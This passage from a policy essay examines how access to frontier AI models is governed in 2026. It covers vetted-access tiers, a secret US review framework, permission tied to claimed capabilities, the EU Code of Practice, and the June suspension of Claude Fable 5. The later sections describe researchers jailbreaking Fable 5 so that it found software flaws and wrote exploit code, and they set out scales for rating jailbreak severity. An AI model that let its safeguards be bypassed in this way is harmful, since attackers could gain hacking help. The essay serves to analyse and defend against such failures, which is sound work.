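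OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has tiers called Blue and Red. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity and trustworthiness, the risks, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Individuals must be at least 18, and OpenAI says they should have hardware security keys and identity verification in place, among other things. OpenAI may also ask organisations about their security expertise and the defensive work they want to support.

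On 30 September 2026, Google also withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being and released it only to a limited group, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

### The executive order of June 2026

The US government has also begun to influence who gets access. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, a week before the launch of Fable 5. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under it, developers would be able to:

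- ask the government whether a model they are building is a "covered frontier model";
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners;
- work with the government to choose those partners.

Under the order, a covered frontier model is one whose hacking capabilities pass a threshold on a classified set of tests. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, points out that the NSA is an intelligence agency and not a civilian regulator. The definition covers only hacking, so a model that was dangerous solely because of its knowledge of biology would not qualify.

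The order also disclaims any power to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A developer may legally stay out of the framework, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, advise companies that doing so may make it harder to win government contracts or to be chosen as trusted partners.

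On 26 June, OpenAI gave its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, quotes the company's objection that such a process should not "become the long-term default". The Center for American Progress, a think tank, cites a report of 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

That month the White House also launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that coordinates fixes for software flaws. Quartz (2026), citing the broadcaster CNBC, reported that Gold Eagle would have authority over which partners received new models. In CNBC's own story, reprinted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases.

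Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework, which officials finished by the August deadline but did not publish, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). People briefed on the framework told Axios that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either term (*Scoop*, 2026). During the 30 days, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it.

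In September Axios reported that companies were working largely from memory, because the White House had not let them copy or photograph the framework's final text. One source summarised its definition of a covered model as "you know what I mean". The framework had no process for companies to report incidents publicly. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes uncertainty about the trusted partner programme. The framework was still secret on 13 October, and *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

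That description fits what happened to GPT-5.6 better than "voluntary" does. The order created no licence, but a company that depends on the government for contracts, access to partners and export permission will find its requests hard to refuse. The government had shown this two weeks before OpenAI's limited launch, when its use of export controls led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5.

### Sorting users instead of uses

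Vetted access resembles tiered consent, in which biobank donors accept or refuse categories of research on their own samples. But with vetted access, a developer or a government decides which users qualify, and the people whom those users might harm have no say. A clinic, for example, cannot declare its booking system off limits to everyone with Red Team Access. It relies instead on the rule that a system's owner must authorise each test. Anthropic asks applicants to confirm that they will follow this rule, but cannot easily check that they do.

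Consent for governance is the closer comparison, but it depends on rules that people can examine. Anthropic publishes its criteria, so critics can at least dispute them. The framework agreed in Washington does not meet this condition, because neither the public nor most developers are allowed to read it.

### Whether identity shows intent

Checking a passport confirms a user's identity but doesn't reveal what they plan to do. Skilled attackers can also register a company and wait a year to appear legitimate, and an honest firm may employ a tester who misuses its access.

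Vetting can still help without establishing anyone's intentions, as long as criminals find it harder to pass than defenders do. In the earlier example, 1,000 people send the same request to find flaws in a program, and ten of them are criminals. If a vetting process approved nine in ten defenders and one in ten criminals, the model would answer 891 defenders and one criminal, which no filter on the requests alone could achieve.

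The figures are invented, and nobody has published real ones. A criminal who still gets access can also do more harm than before, because the tool is stronger and has fewer safeguards. Anthropic tries to limit the damage by capping the number of users in the upper tiers, requiring most participants to let it keep their data for monitoring, and reserving the right to withdraw access. These measures depend on noticing misuse after it has started. They are probably enough for finding flaws, because an attacker who finds one still has work to do, but they are probably a poor safeguard for any capability that could cause a disaster in one use.

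### Large firms and favoured countries

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes AI companies as a new centre of power because they help decide which defenders get the best tools. A security company with early access can find flaws that its competitors miss, and may win their customers.

Some developers of AI models also know more than others about the government's rules. Fortune (2026) reports that much of the industry does not know the government's thresholds or its list of trusted partners. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that only big companies have read the rules and that open-source developers were largely left out.

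Anthropic has made access less dependent on a firm's size by offering Defense Access to independent researchers and volunteers who maintain open-source software. It has also promised $35 million in credits for securing such software. The upper tiers still favour organisations that can afford certificates and managed devices. Some of that preference is justified, because a thief could steal access from a small firm with poor security. There is no similar justification for secret rules, because a government can publish who may apply, how it decides and how to appeal while keeping its test questions classified.

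Nationality is harder to defend as a test for early access. In June, Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to organisations in more than fifteen countries, and it intends to add more in the US and abroad. But the US government helps review every new applicant for the highest tier, and Axios found it unclear whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that decisions about access are quietly moving out of open politics.

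A power company in a country that the US government distrusts faces the same criminals as one in Ohio, but it may have to wait longer for help and has no political say in the country that makes it wait. The best available answer is to give such companies finished software patches instead of the model, because a patch to widely used software protects everyone who installs it, whatever their nationality.

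### What a small group can miss

Early access is meant to reveal problems while few people can exploit them, but a small group of users is likely to miss rare ones. Suppose each user independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding a hidden capability. The chance that at least one of *n* users finds it is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ, which is about 5% for 5,000 early users and more than 99.99% for a million. If 5,000 early users don't find the capability, that is therefore very weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

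Early users are a selected group, which helps in some ways. A cryptographer who spends weeks on a problem may find something a million casual users never would, and an Anthropic researcher, not the public, elicited the attack on HAWK. But experts chosen for one field mostly test that field. A group of security companies would be unlikely to notice that a model can infer dementia from discharge letters.

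The division between Fable and Mythos has the same weakness. It withholds capabilities only in the subjects that Anthropic's classifiers cover, and everything else reaches the public on the first day. The company can reduce the problem by blocking a whole subject when testers find something worrying in part of it. Before the launch, Anthropic found that its Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell better than specialised models did, although nobody had explicitly trained them for the task. Partly because of such results, Fable 5 at first passed most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8. That precaution covers related abilities nobody has found yet, but it also means refusing a great deal of harmless science, and it doesn't help with subjects that no one thought to worry about.

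### How long the head start lasts

Restricted access delays attackers only until they can get a similar model elsewhere. The arrival of similar open-weight models gives a rough measure of that delay, since nobody can vet the people who download them. The US framework does not restrain the strongest open-weight models, which are Chinese. A source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said "China doesn't care about that", referring to staying in Washington's good graces.

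In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, published in December 2026, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October the research group Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. The cybersecurity estimate is more relevant to Mythos, and it can be compared with what happened after Anthropic announced access to Mythos Preview on 7 April.

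| Event | Weeks after 7 April 2026 |
|---|---|
| About 150 more organisations join Project Glasswing | 8 |
| Some business customers can scan their code with Mythos 5 | 19 |
| Security teams can apply for Mythos-class models through the expanded programme | 26 |
| An open-weight model matches Mythos Preview at hacking, if Epoch AI's gap holds | 26 to 30 |

On this estimate, the first partners had about half a year to repair their software. Most other defenders could apply for direct access only when the head start on Mythos Preview was nearly over. By then Anthropic was offering them newer models, so they may still have been ahead of attackers, but each new model also makes it possible to find new flaws. If a 30-day government review delayed the partners' access and open-weight developers kept working at the same pace, the review would use up about a seventh of the head start.

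The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Restricting a model may slow its imitators, who would have fewer of its answers to train on, but a rival company could end the head start early by releasing an equally capable hosted model with weak safeguards. Both measurements come from abilities people already know how to test. Nobody can say how far behind open-weight models are on an undiscovered capability, and some may already have it.

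Once a comparable open-weight model is available, vetting no longer keeps the capability from determined criminals, but it still delays small companies and foreign hospitals that would rather use a supported product than run a model themselves. When developers impose a restriction, they should therefore set a date for reviewing it. A reasonable starting point would be six months for hacking and three months for most other capabilities.

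## Permission that must be renewed when a new capability is found

A review date fixed in advance will seldom coincide with the discovery of a new capability, so developers, regulators and hospitals can instead tie permission to what they believe a model can do. Under *capability-conditional permission*, the people who approve a release write down the claims about the model's abilities that persuaded them, and the permission lasts only while those claims remain true. If a discovery proves one of the claims false, they must decide again whether to give permission.

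Suppose the hospital that summarises discharge letters had recorded the claim that its model could not identify an illness not mentioned in the letter. The table compares permission that depends on this claim with permission limited to a purpose and permission that lasts a year.

| Event | Limited to summaries | Lasts one year | Depends on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff find that the model can infer dementia | Summaries continue, but staff may not search for dementia | Continues until the year ends | The hospital must decide again |
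| A year passes and nobody finds anything new | Continues | Ends | Continues |
| Staff draft job advertisements, which everyone knew the model could do | Not allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The hospital has reason to decide again even if nobody wants to search for dementia. A curious employee could now learn something private from a letter that seemed harmless, so the hospital may want to limit who can question the model. People can also misuse abilities that everyone knew about, so the hospital still needs a purpose limit. Saparning proposes deployment certificates that would combine a purpose limit and an expiry date with suspension if new information arose.

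No test can prove that a model will never do something. To make a usable claim, a developer therefore states how hard people have tried to make the model do it, or how hard an attacker would have to try. For example, a developer might claim that ten experienced hackers with €1 million and several months could not use its model to shut down a power grid.

### Thresholds in developers' own frameworks

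METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published rules for managing severe risks from their models. Many of these rules use *capability thresholds*, which describe an ability and the safeguards a developer needs once a model has it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High in cybersecurity by, for example, "automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities". It can reach Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". The process works like this:

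1. Before release, staff test a version that hardly ever refuses, using the best tools available, to estimate what a determined attacker could get from the model.
2. A group of company leaders judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and recommends what to do. OpenAI's top management makes the final decision.
3. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release. At Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough.
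4. Some later changes reopen the assessment. They include letting customers train the model further, releasing its weights, and updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability".

The changes in the last step all alter the model or how OpenAI offers it. A discovery about an unchanged model fits better under a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published on 28 May to explain how it complies with Californian and EU rules. Under the framework, OpenAI will update its report on a model sold in the EU if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined". OpenAI also treats any single round of capability tests as "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling", so it expects people to find more capabilities later. It rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, High in cybersecurity, and has since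 warned of a "potential shift" to Critical.

The 8 July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and one concerns AI that automates research. None concerns cyberattacks, so the attack on HAWK would not have crossed any of them.

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models. It promises an extra analysis when it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model, and another "within 30 days of determining" that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Neither promise covers a discovery about a model already released, which could wait for the next regular report. The 30 days start when Anthropic makes that determination, not when somebody reports a problem.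 Anthropic says the policy is not meant to be comprehensive and that it handles legal requirements in separate documents.

Google DeepMind requires a *safety case*, a reasoned argument that a model's severe risks are acceptably low. Google DeepMind (2025) said a governance body must approve the case before general release, and staff would keep reviewing it afterwards. A critique of the latest version of the framework, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, objects that the company still relies on "internal judgment with limited external accountability".

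That objection applies to the whole approach, because the company that wants to sell the model also writes the conditions and judges whether it has met them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) quotes xAI's view that the benefits of deployment "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". It also reports finding no public framework for three developers.

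Companies can also rewrite their conditions, as biobanks can change the governance that donors agreed to. Anthropic issued five versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the first of the five broke promises on which many people had based important decisions.

### The EU Code of Practice

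The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, contains similar commitments, overseen by a regulator. Its safety chapter, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, is for developers of the most powerful models. Signing the Code is a voluntary way to meet the AI Act's mandatory duties. According to *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025), breaches of the Act can bring fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and in extreme cases the AI Office can call for a model to be withdrawn from the market. Enforcement starts on 2 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

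Before selling a model, the developer must send the AI Office a report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. The report must also list the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that explanation would no longer hold. This is close to capability-conditional permission, but the AI Office does not have to approve the report.

The developer must then monitor the model after release. Suggested methods include rewards for people who report flaws, anonymous reporting channels, and watching public forums and known malicious software for signs of misuse. The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its explanation no longer holds. The Code gives five examples:

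- one of the conditions the developer listed "has materialised";
- the model's capabilities, tendencies or means of acting "have changed or will change materially", for example through further training, new tools or more computing power at run time;
- people use the model, or build it into other systems, in materially different ways;
- "serious incidents and/or near misses" have occurred with this model or a similar one;
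- new developments, such as better test methods, suggest that the original assessment is "materially inaccurate".

A capability the model had all along does not clearly fit the second example, because the model has not changed, and the fifth example covers it better. If a developer had assumed that its model could not break new cryptography, a result like the HAWK attack would show that the assessment was wrong, though the developer would still have to judge whether the error mattered to a large-scale risk.

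The Code also requires a new report every six months on each developer's most capable models, unless the model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting "have not changed". OpenAI's framework words this exception more loosely, requiring only that capabilities have not "materially changed". Under a literal reading of either wording, a developer who discovered a capability the model already had could skip the next report, so regulators should say that new knowledge counts as a change.

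Separate deadlines apply once a model has contributed to serious harm, or the developer has good reason to suspect that it has.

| Harm | First report due after the developer learns of its model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

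If somebody finds a dangerous capability before it has hurt anyone, none of these deadlines applies. The developer need only update its report within "a reasonable amount of time".

### Changes approved in advance

US medical device law offers a way to avoid a new decision after every small change. Since December 2022, it has expressly allowed the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with a device. In the plan, the company describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

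Suppose a company sells software that looks for tumours on lung scans. Its plan might let it retrain the software on images from new scanners if the new version misses no more tumours than the old one. Similarly, the hospital could accept any new version of its discharge-letter model that summarises 500 test letters at least as accurately as the current one and still fails to identify illnesses the letters do not mention.

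These plans cover changes that a company makes on purpose. If doctors found that the unchanged lung software could also predict heart disease, the company could not market it for that use under the plan. A plan can therefore reduce the number of routine reviews and leave more time to review discoveries, but it cannot authorise a capability that nobody described.

### One discovery from report to decision

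A hypothetical case shows how the Code would handle a discovery and what it does not settle. A developer sells a hosted model in the EU. The developer reports, based on tests with 10 million tokens, that the model cannot attack a power company's network without human help. It lists success at this task as a condition that would undermine its case for release.

| Date in 2026 | What happens | What the Code requires |
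|---|---|---|
| Monday 5 October | An independent evaluator reports that the model completes a simulated attack in four of ten attempts with 100 million tokens | Developers must give such evaluators free access |
| Friday 9 October | The developer gets the same result and stops long runs for customers it has not vetted | It must restrict or withdraw the model as necessary if the risk is not acceptable |
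| Friday 30 October | After a full reassessment, the developer decides to allow long runs only for vetted security teams, and confirms a new report | It must reassess within a reasonable time |
| Friday 6 November | The AI Office has the new report | Five business days after the developer confirms it |
| Monday 16 November | The evaluator publishes the finding | The developer can normally delay publication for no more than 30 business days |

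The Code sets time limits for only the last two intervals. A slower developer could spend months on the steps before them, so a better rule would also set deadlines for repeating the test and for deciding.

A permission should be reopened when a second team can repeat the result that revealed a new capability, not after a single strange answer. For the most dangerous capabilities, waiting for certainty is a mistake. OpenAI, for example, says it has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had.

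The Code requires developers to report newly discovered capabilities, although users and outside researchers will make many of the discoveries. It forbids developers to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules. A hospital could go further and require its staff to report unexpected capabilities, since it can enforce this through their contracts.

In the example, the developer decides whether to renew permission, and the AI Office can intervene later. The Code says that the executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development, unless the company is small. This helps, but that executive still works for a company that loses money when it restricts a model. If a mistake could kill many people, a regulator should make the decision instead.

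A developer that deliberately changes a model must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. If a new ability is discovered after release, however, the model can stay on sale during the reassessment, even though people may already be using that ability. A sensible default is to block the ability at once and keep the rest of the model available, as the developer did here with long runs.

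Companies that build on a model can ask for its documentation and should normally receive it within 14 days, according to the Future of Life Institute. But customers cannot count on uninterrupted access to the model, as the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 showed. Documentation is little help to a hospital that loses its model overnight, so the developer should give customers prompt notice, a reason and an older model to use in the meantime. If the danger allows, it should also give them time to switch.

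### Developers who would rather not know

If discovering a new capability can take a product off the market, its developer has a reason not to look. Developers can also miss capabilities unintentionally. Anthropic (2026) still publishes its 2024 admission that some of its tests left out basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It judged that the tests had probably not missed much as a result.

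The Code requires developers to include open-ended tests for "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises a further requirement, that testers' elicitation efforts match the capabilities of people who might misuse the model. Developers must also give outside evaluators the version with the fewest safeguards. But the Code requires only an "adequate number" of these evaluators, and developers publish the criteria for choosing them.

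A better remedy is to make developers treat a threshold as crossed until they can show otherwise, so that they gain nothing by skipping the tests. Anthropic came close to this in February 2026. It had concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but said that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model rather than rely on that conclusion alone. A rule could make this compulsory, although it would also delay some harmless models because their developers could not prove the models were below the threshold.

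### Too many reviews

Consent fatigue can also affect a regulator, whose staff may stop reading reports carefully if they receive too many. The risk depends on how many models the rule covers. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that it would apply to between 5 and 15 developers. If each had one leading model, six-monthly updates would produce 10 to 30 reports a year. But Soder and Prović estimated in July 2025 that about 33 models already exceeded the computing threshold for these rules, and discoveries would prompt further reports.

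An office with enough specialists could read that many reports, and the drafters supported a proposal to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. But more frequent testing can also make each test worse. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened its interval between tests from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed elicitation. Regulators should therefore reserve full reviews for discoveries that contradict a recorded claim, and use plans like the FDA's for routine updates.

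### Capabilities missing from the list

Thresholds work only for capabilities that someone has thought of and judged serious enough to include. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to repair. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In April 2025 the company stopped tracking persuasion under its framework because persuasion did not meet these criteria. The EU Code includes large-scale manipulation among its four specified risks, and OpenAI's later governance framework also covers it, so a capability can be on one list and missing from another.

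Companies can add lower thresholds as warning signs. Google DeepMind (2025) describes "tracked capability levels", which it added in April 2026 to spot less extreme risks sooner. Even so, developers' lists of catastrophes are unlikely to include a model that infers dementia from discharge letters. The hospital has to write that condition itself, which it can do only if someone has already thought of the possibility.

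The hospital would benefit from a general condition that requires a new decision whenever staff find a capability that would have changed the original approval if the committee had known about it. The hospital can ask the people who signed the approval, whereas Iceland's ethics committee had to guess what donors would have said. The condition is vague, and staff will sometimes misjudge whether it applies, but it covers capabilities that nobody could have listed in advance.

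### Models that nobody can take back

This assumes that someone can act on a new decision. The developer of a hosted model can switch it off, but the developer of an open-weight model has no control over downloaded copies and may not know who has them. The Code tells developers to "withdraw, or recall" a model if necessary, but a recall notice would not delete those copies. Biobanks have a similar problem with data they have already sent to researchers, though they usually know who has it.

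Some measures still help:

- Websites can remove the files and cloud companies can stop running the model, which would deter casual users.
- The developer can keep the weights of later versions private, so that the public copy gradually falls behind.
- Governments can punish harmful uses and restrict who may use the model in hospitals, banks or power stations.
- Defenders can repair the flaws that the model is able to exploit.

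None of these measures stops a determined criminal who already has a copy. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, treats biological and cyber misuse of hosted models as relatively low-stakes, partly because a developer can "undeploy" the model. That is reasonable for most cyberattacks but less so for biological weapons, because a single successful attack could be catastrophic.

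The first decision on an open-weight model should be stricter because the developer cannot withdraw the model later. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that users will find a capability that causes €10 million of harm a month. If the developer can withdraw the model after one month, the expected harm is €1 million. If the weights are public and the harm continues for two years until defences catch up, it is €24 million. The open-weight release would therefore need much larger benefits to justify it. Testers should also try harder to find dangerous capabilities before releasing the weights, because attackers will be able to retrain the model and remove its safeguards. OpenAI's framework mentions further training as part of the tests if the company plans to release the weights.

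Supporters of open release have good replies. Thousands of independent researchers can examine an open-weight model, which makes it harder for a developer to avoid discoveries. A hospital can run the model on its own computers, keep patients' letters there, and keep using it if the developer changes its mind. Withdrawing a hosted model achieves little if criminals can download an equally capable one, so in that case the calculation exaggerates the difference.

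That last reply is persuasive for a model that adds little to what people can already download. It does not apply to the first open-weight model to reach a dangerous level, because no equivalent is available. The stricter test should therefore apply to developers who want to release weights more capable than any already public. They could first offer the model as a hosted service for several months and publish the weights only if nobody finds a capability that would have changed the decision. The Code already suggests initially withholding the weights as a possible safeguard. Researchers and hospitals would have to wait longer for the weights, but people could look for hidden capabilities while the developer can still withdraw the model.

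## The suspension and return of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days after launch, Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 for everyone because of a US government order. The government issued the order in response to researchers at Amazon getting past one of the model's safeguards. Anthropic could still withdraw the model because it had never published the weights. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

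| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, for selected partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts foreigners' access to both models, and Anthropic suspends them for all users |
| 26 June | The department lets Mythos 5 return for a list of US organisations |
| 30 June | The department withdraws its controls on both models |
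| 1 July | Fable 5 returns for users worldwide |

### The order and its withdrawal

The government first tried persuasion. An official quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* said the administration had asked Anthropic, without success, to pause the release. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) also mentions reported requests that the company withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted.

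A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), it required Anthropic, "until further notice", to get an individual licence before exporting either model or releasing it to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed.

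Because the order took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, the company cut off Americans too. Its older models stayed available.

Two weeks later, Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return for organisations named in an annex to a new letter. The annex listed more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick as writing that talks had "yielded significant progress" and that he could change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed unavailable until 30 June, when Lutnick withdrew the controls after what he called an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

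### What the Amazon researchers found

Getting past a model's safeguards is called *jailbreaking*. The Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic then compared Fable 5 with weaker models. Many of them, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had not exposed any hacking ability unique to its most powerful models.

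These tests are good evidence that the finding was minor, but Anthropic ran them itself and wanted its product back. Its account does not describe how much guidance the weaker models received, and a model told where to look has an easier task than one that must search a whole program. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the evening of the order, described only "previously known, minor vulnerabilities" and did not mention the exploit code.

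Anthropic later called the work in the report "routine defensive" security. That description is generous for the exploit code. In July the company published a list of high-risk activities it expected Fable 5's filters to block, and the list included exploit development. Still, eight other models can write the same demonstration, so an attacker gains little from it.

While the model was offline, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also raises more false alarms. Anthropic says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

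### The government's reasons and conditions

Lutnick's June letter cited laws on technology that an adversary's military intelligence services might use, but gave no details of the danger. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from the US think tank CNAS, reports that the administration attributed the finding to a "highly credible trusted partner". Officials also told Axios that Anthropic had not responded seriously to Amazon's concerns.

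Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), faced questions about the order at a congressional hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he declined to confirm whether Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, adding that the government had evaluated the risks of spreading the model. He pointed to CAISI as the body that does such assessments. None of these statements explains what an attacker could have done with the bypass that they could not have done with another model.

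Anthropic made three promises in return for the lifting of the controls, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. It would look for security risks and deal with them, contribute to standards for later models, and tell officials about any malicious activity it found. Anthropic published a longer set of commitments the same day:

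- It will give government testers early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards and help from its own staff.
- It will investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, notify officials, and share new safeguards so that the government can test them.
- It will set up teams and provide computing power for joint research on AI security.
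- It will work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Early testing and prompt notification deal directly with what went wrong in June, while computing power for government research has much less to do with it. A company whose main product is offline cannot easily refuse such requests, so it is hard to tell which commitments the government needed for safety and which it obtained because it had the leverage. Lutnick also wrote of agreed "protocols and standards" for releases but did not explain them.

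### A failed safeguard and the permission it supported

Anthropic had known since the spring that its Mythos-class models could find and exploit software flaws, and it had built Fable 5's filters to keep the public from using that ability. The Amazon researchers showed that one of those filters sometimes failed, but nobody discovered a new capability in June.

The difference does not matter to the victim of an attack. It also does not settle whether a permission should lapse, which depends on the exact claim that persuaded people to allow the release. That claim could be about safeguards as easily as about abilities.

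Anthropic and the government had no written claim about Fable 5's safeguards that both accepted, so each could judge the Amazon report by a different standard. The report disproved the claim that nobody could get past the filters, but Anthropic had never made that claim and had said at launch that perfect resistance was probably impossible. On Anthropic's evidence, it was still true that the public could not use Fable 5 for hacking beyond what weaker models could do.

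The distinction between a failed safeguard and a newly discovered ability does matter when deciding how to end a suspension. A developer can repair a filter, as Anthropic did in under three weeks, but a newly discovered ability normally stays in the model. If permission was withdrawn because a safeguard failed, it should therefore be restored once an independent tester confirms the repair. After a new ability is discovered, someone has to decide whether the model is acceptable at all.

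A minor bypass can also be a sign of a worse one. The Amazon report showed only the least that the technique could do. Anthropic's filters leave a safety margin, so a technique that gets a mildly risky answer may fail on a dangerous request, but the government could not be sure where this one stopped working until someone had tried it on harder tasks. That uncertainty was a better reason for concern than the flaws in the report.

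### Scoring the finding

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in early July Anthropic published a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks in cybersecurity. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), each meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Evaluators add up scores on four criteria. The table applies these criteria to the Amazon finding.

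| Criterion | What it measures | The Amazon finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | 0, if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right |
| Breadth | How many different targets or tasks it works on | Low, but probably above 0 because it revealed several flaws |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack | Hard to score without knowing how many attempts the exploit code took |
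| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | 0 if only Amazon had it and kept it confidential, higher if others found it too |

The result is CJS-0 because Anthropic stops scoring when capability gain is zero. The other rows would count only if an evaluator found some gain. Discoverability might then matter, since CNAS writes that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken Fable 5.

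Evaluators may raise the total if they think it is too low for the danger, for instance because a fix will take a long time, but they may not lower it. The total still depends almost entirely on what Anthropic counts as an existing tool. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell before anyone knew about it would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

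Measuring a jailbreak against existing tools makes sense when deciding whether to withdraw one model, since withdrawing it achieves little if attackers can use another. It works less well as a guide to overall danger, because if several companies release equally dangerous models, each can cite the others' models to justify giving its own jailbreaks a low score.

Anthropic's own case scores zero on its scale, which is convenient for the company. But CNAS independently proposed a scale that also gives a low rating to abilities available elsewhere, so the idea is not merely self-serving. CNAS would also measure whether a jailbreak lasts through a long conversation or a task in which the model acts on its own. More importantly, it wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it on other companies' models, so that the developer would not score its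 own product.

*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported on 10 November that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed a rating system similar to the one security teams use for software flaws. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, criteria close to those in Anthropic's draft. The Forum cannot bind the Commerce Department, so the government would still have to decide what score justifies withdrawing a model.

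### Whether using a model is an export

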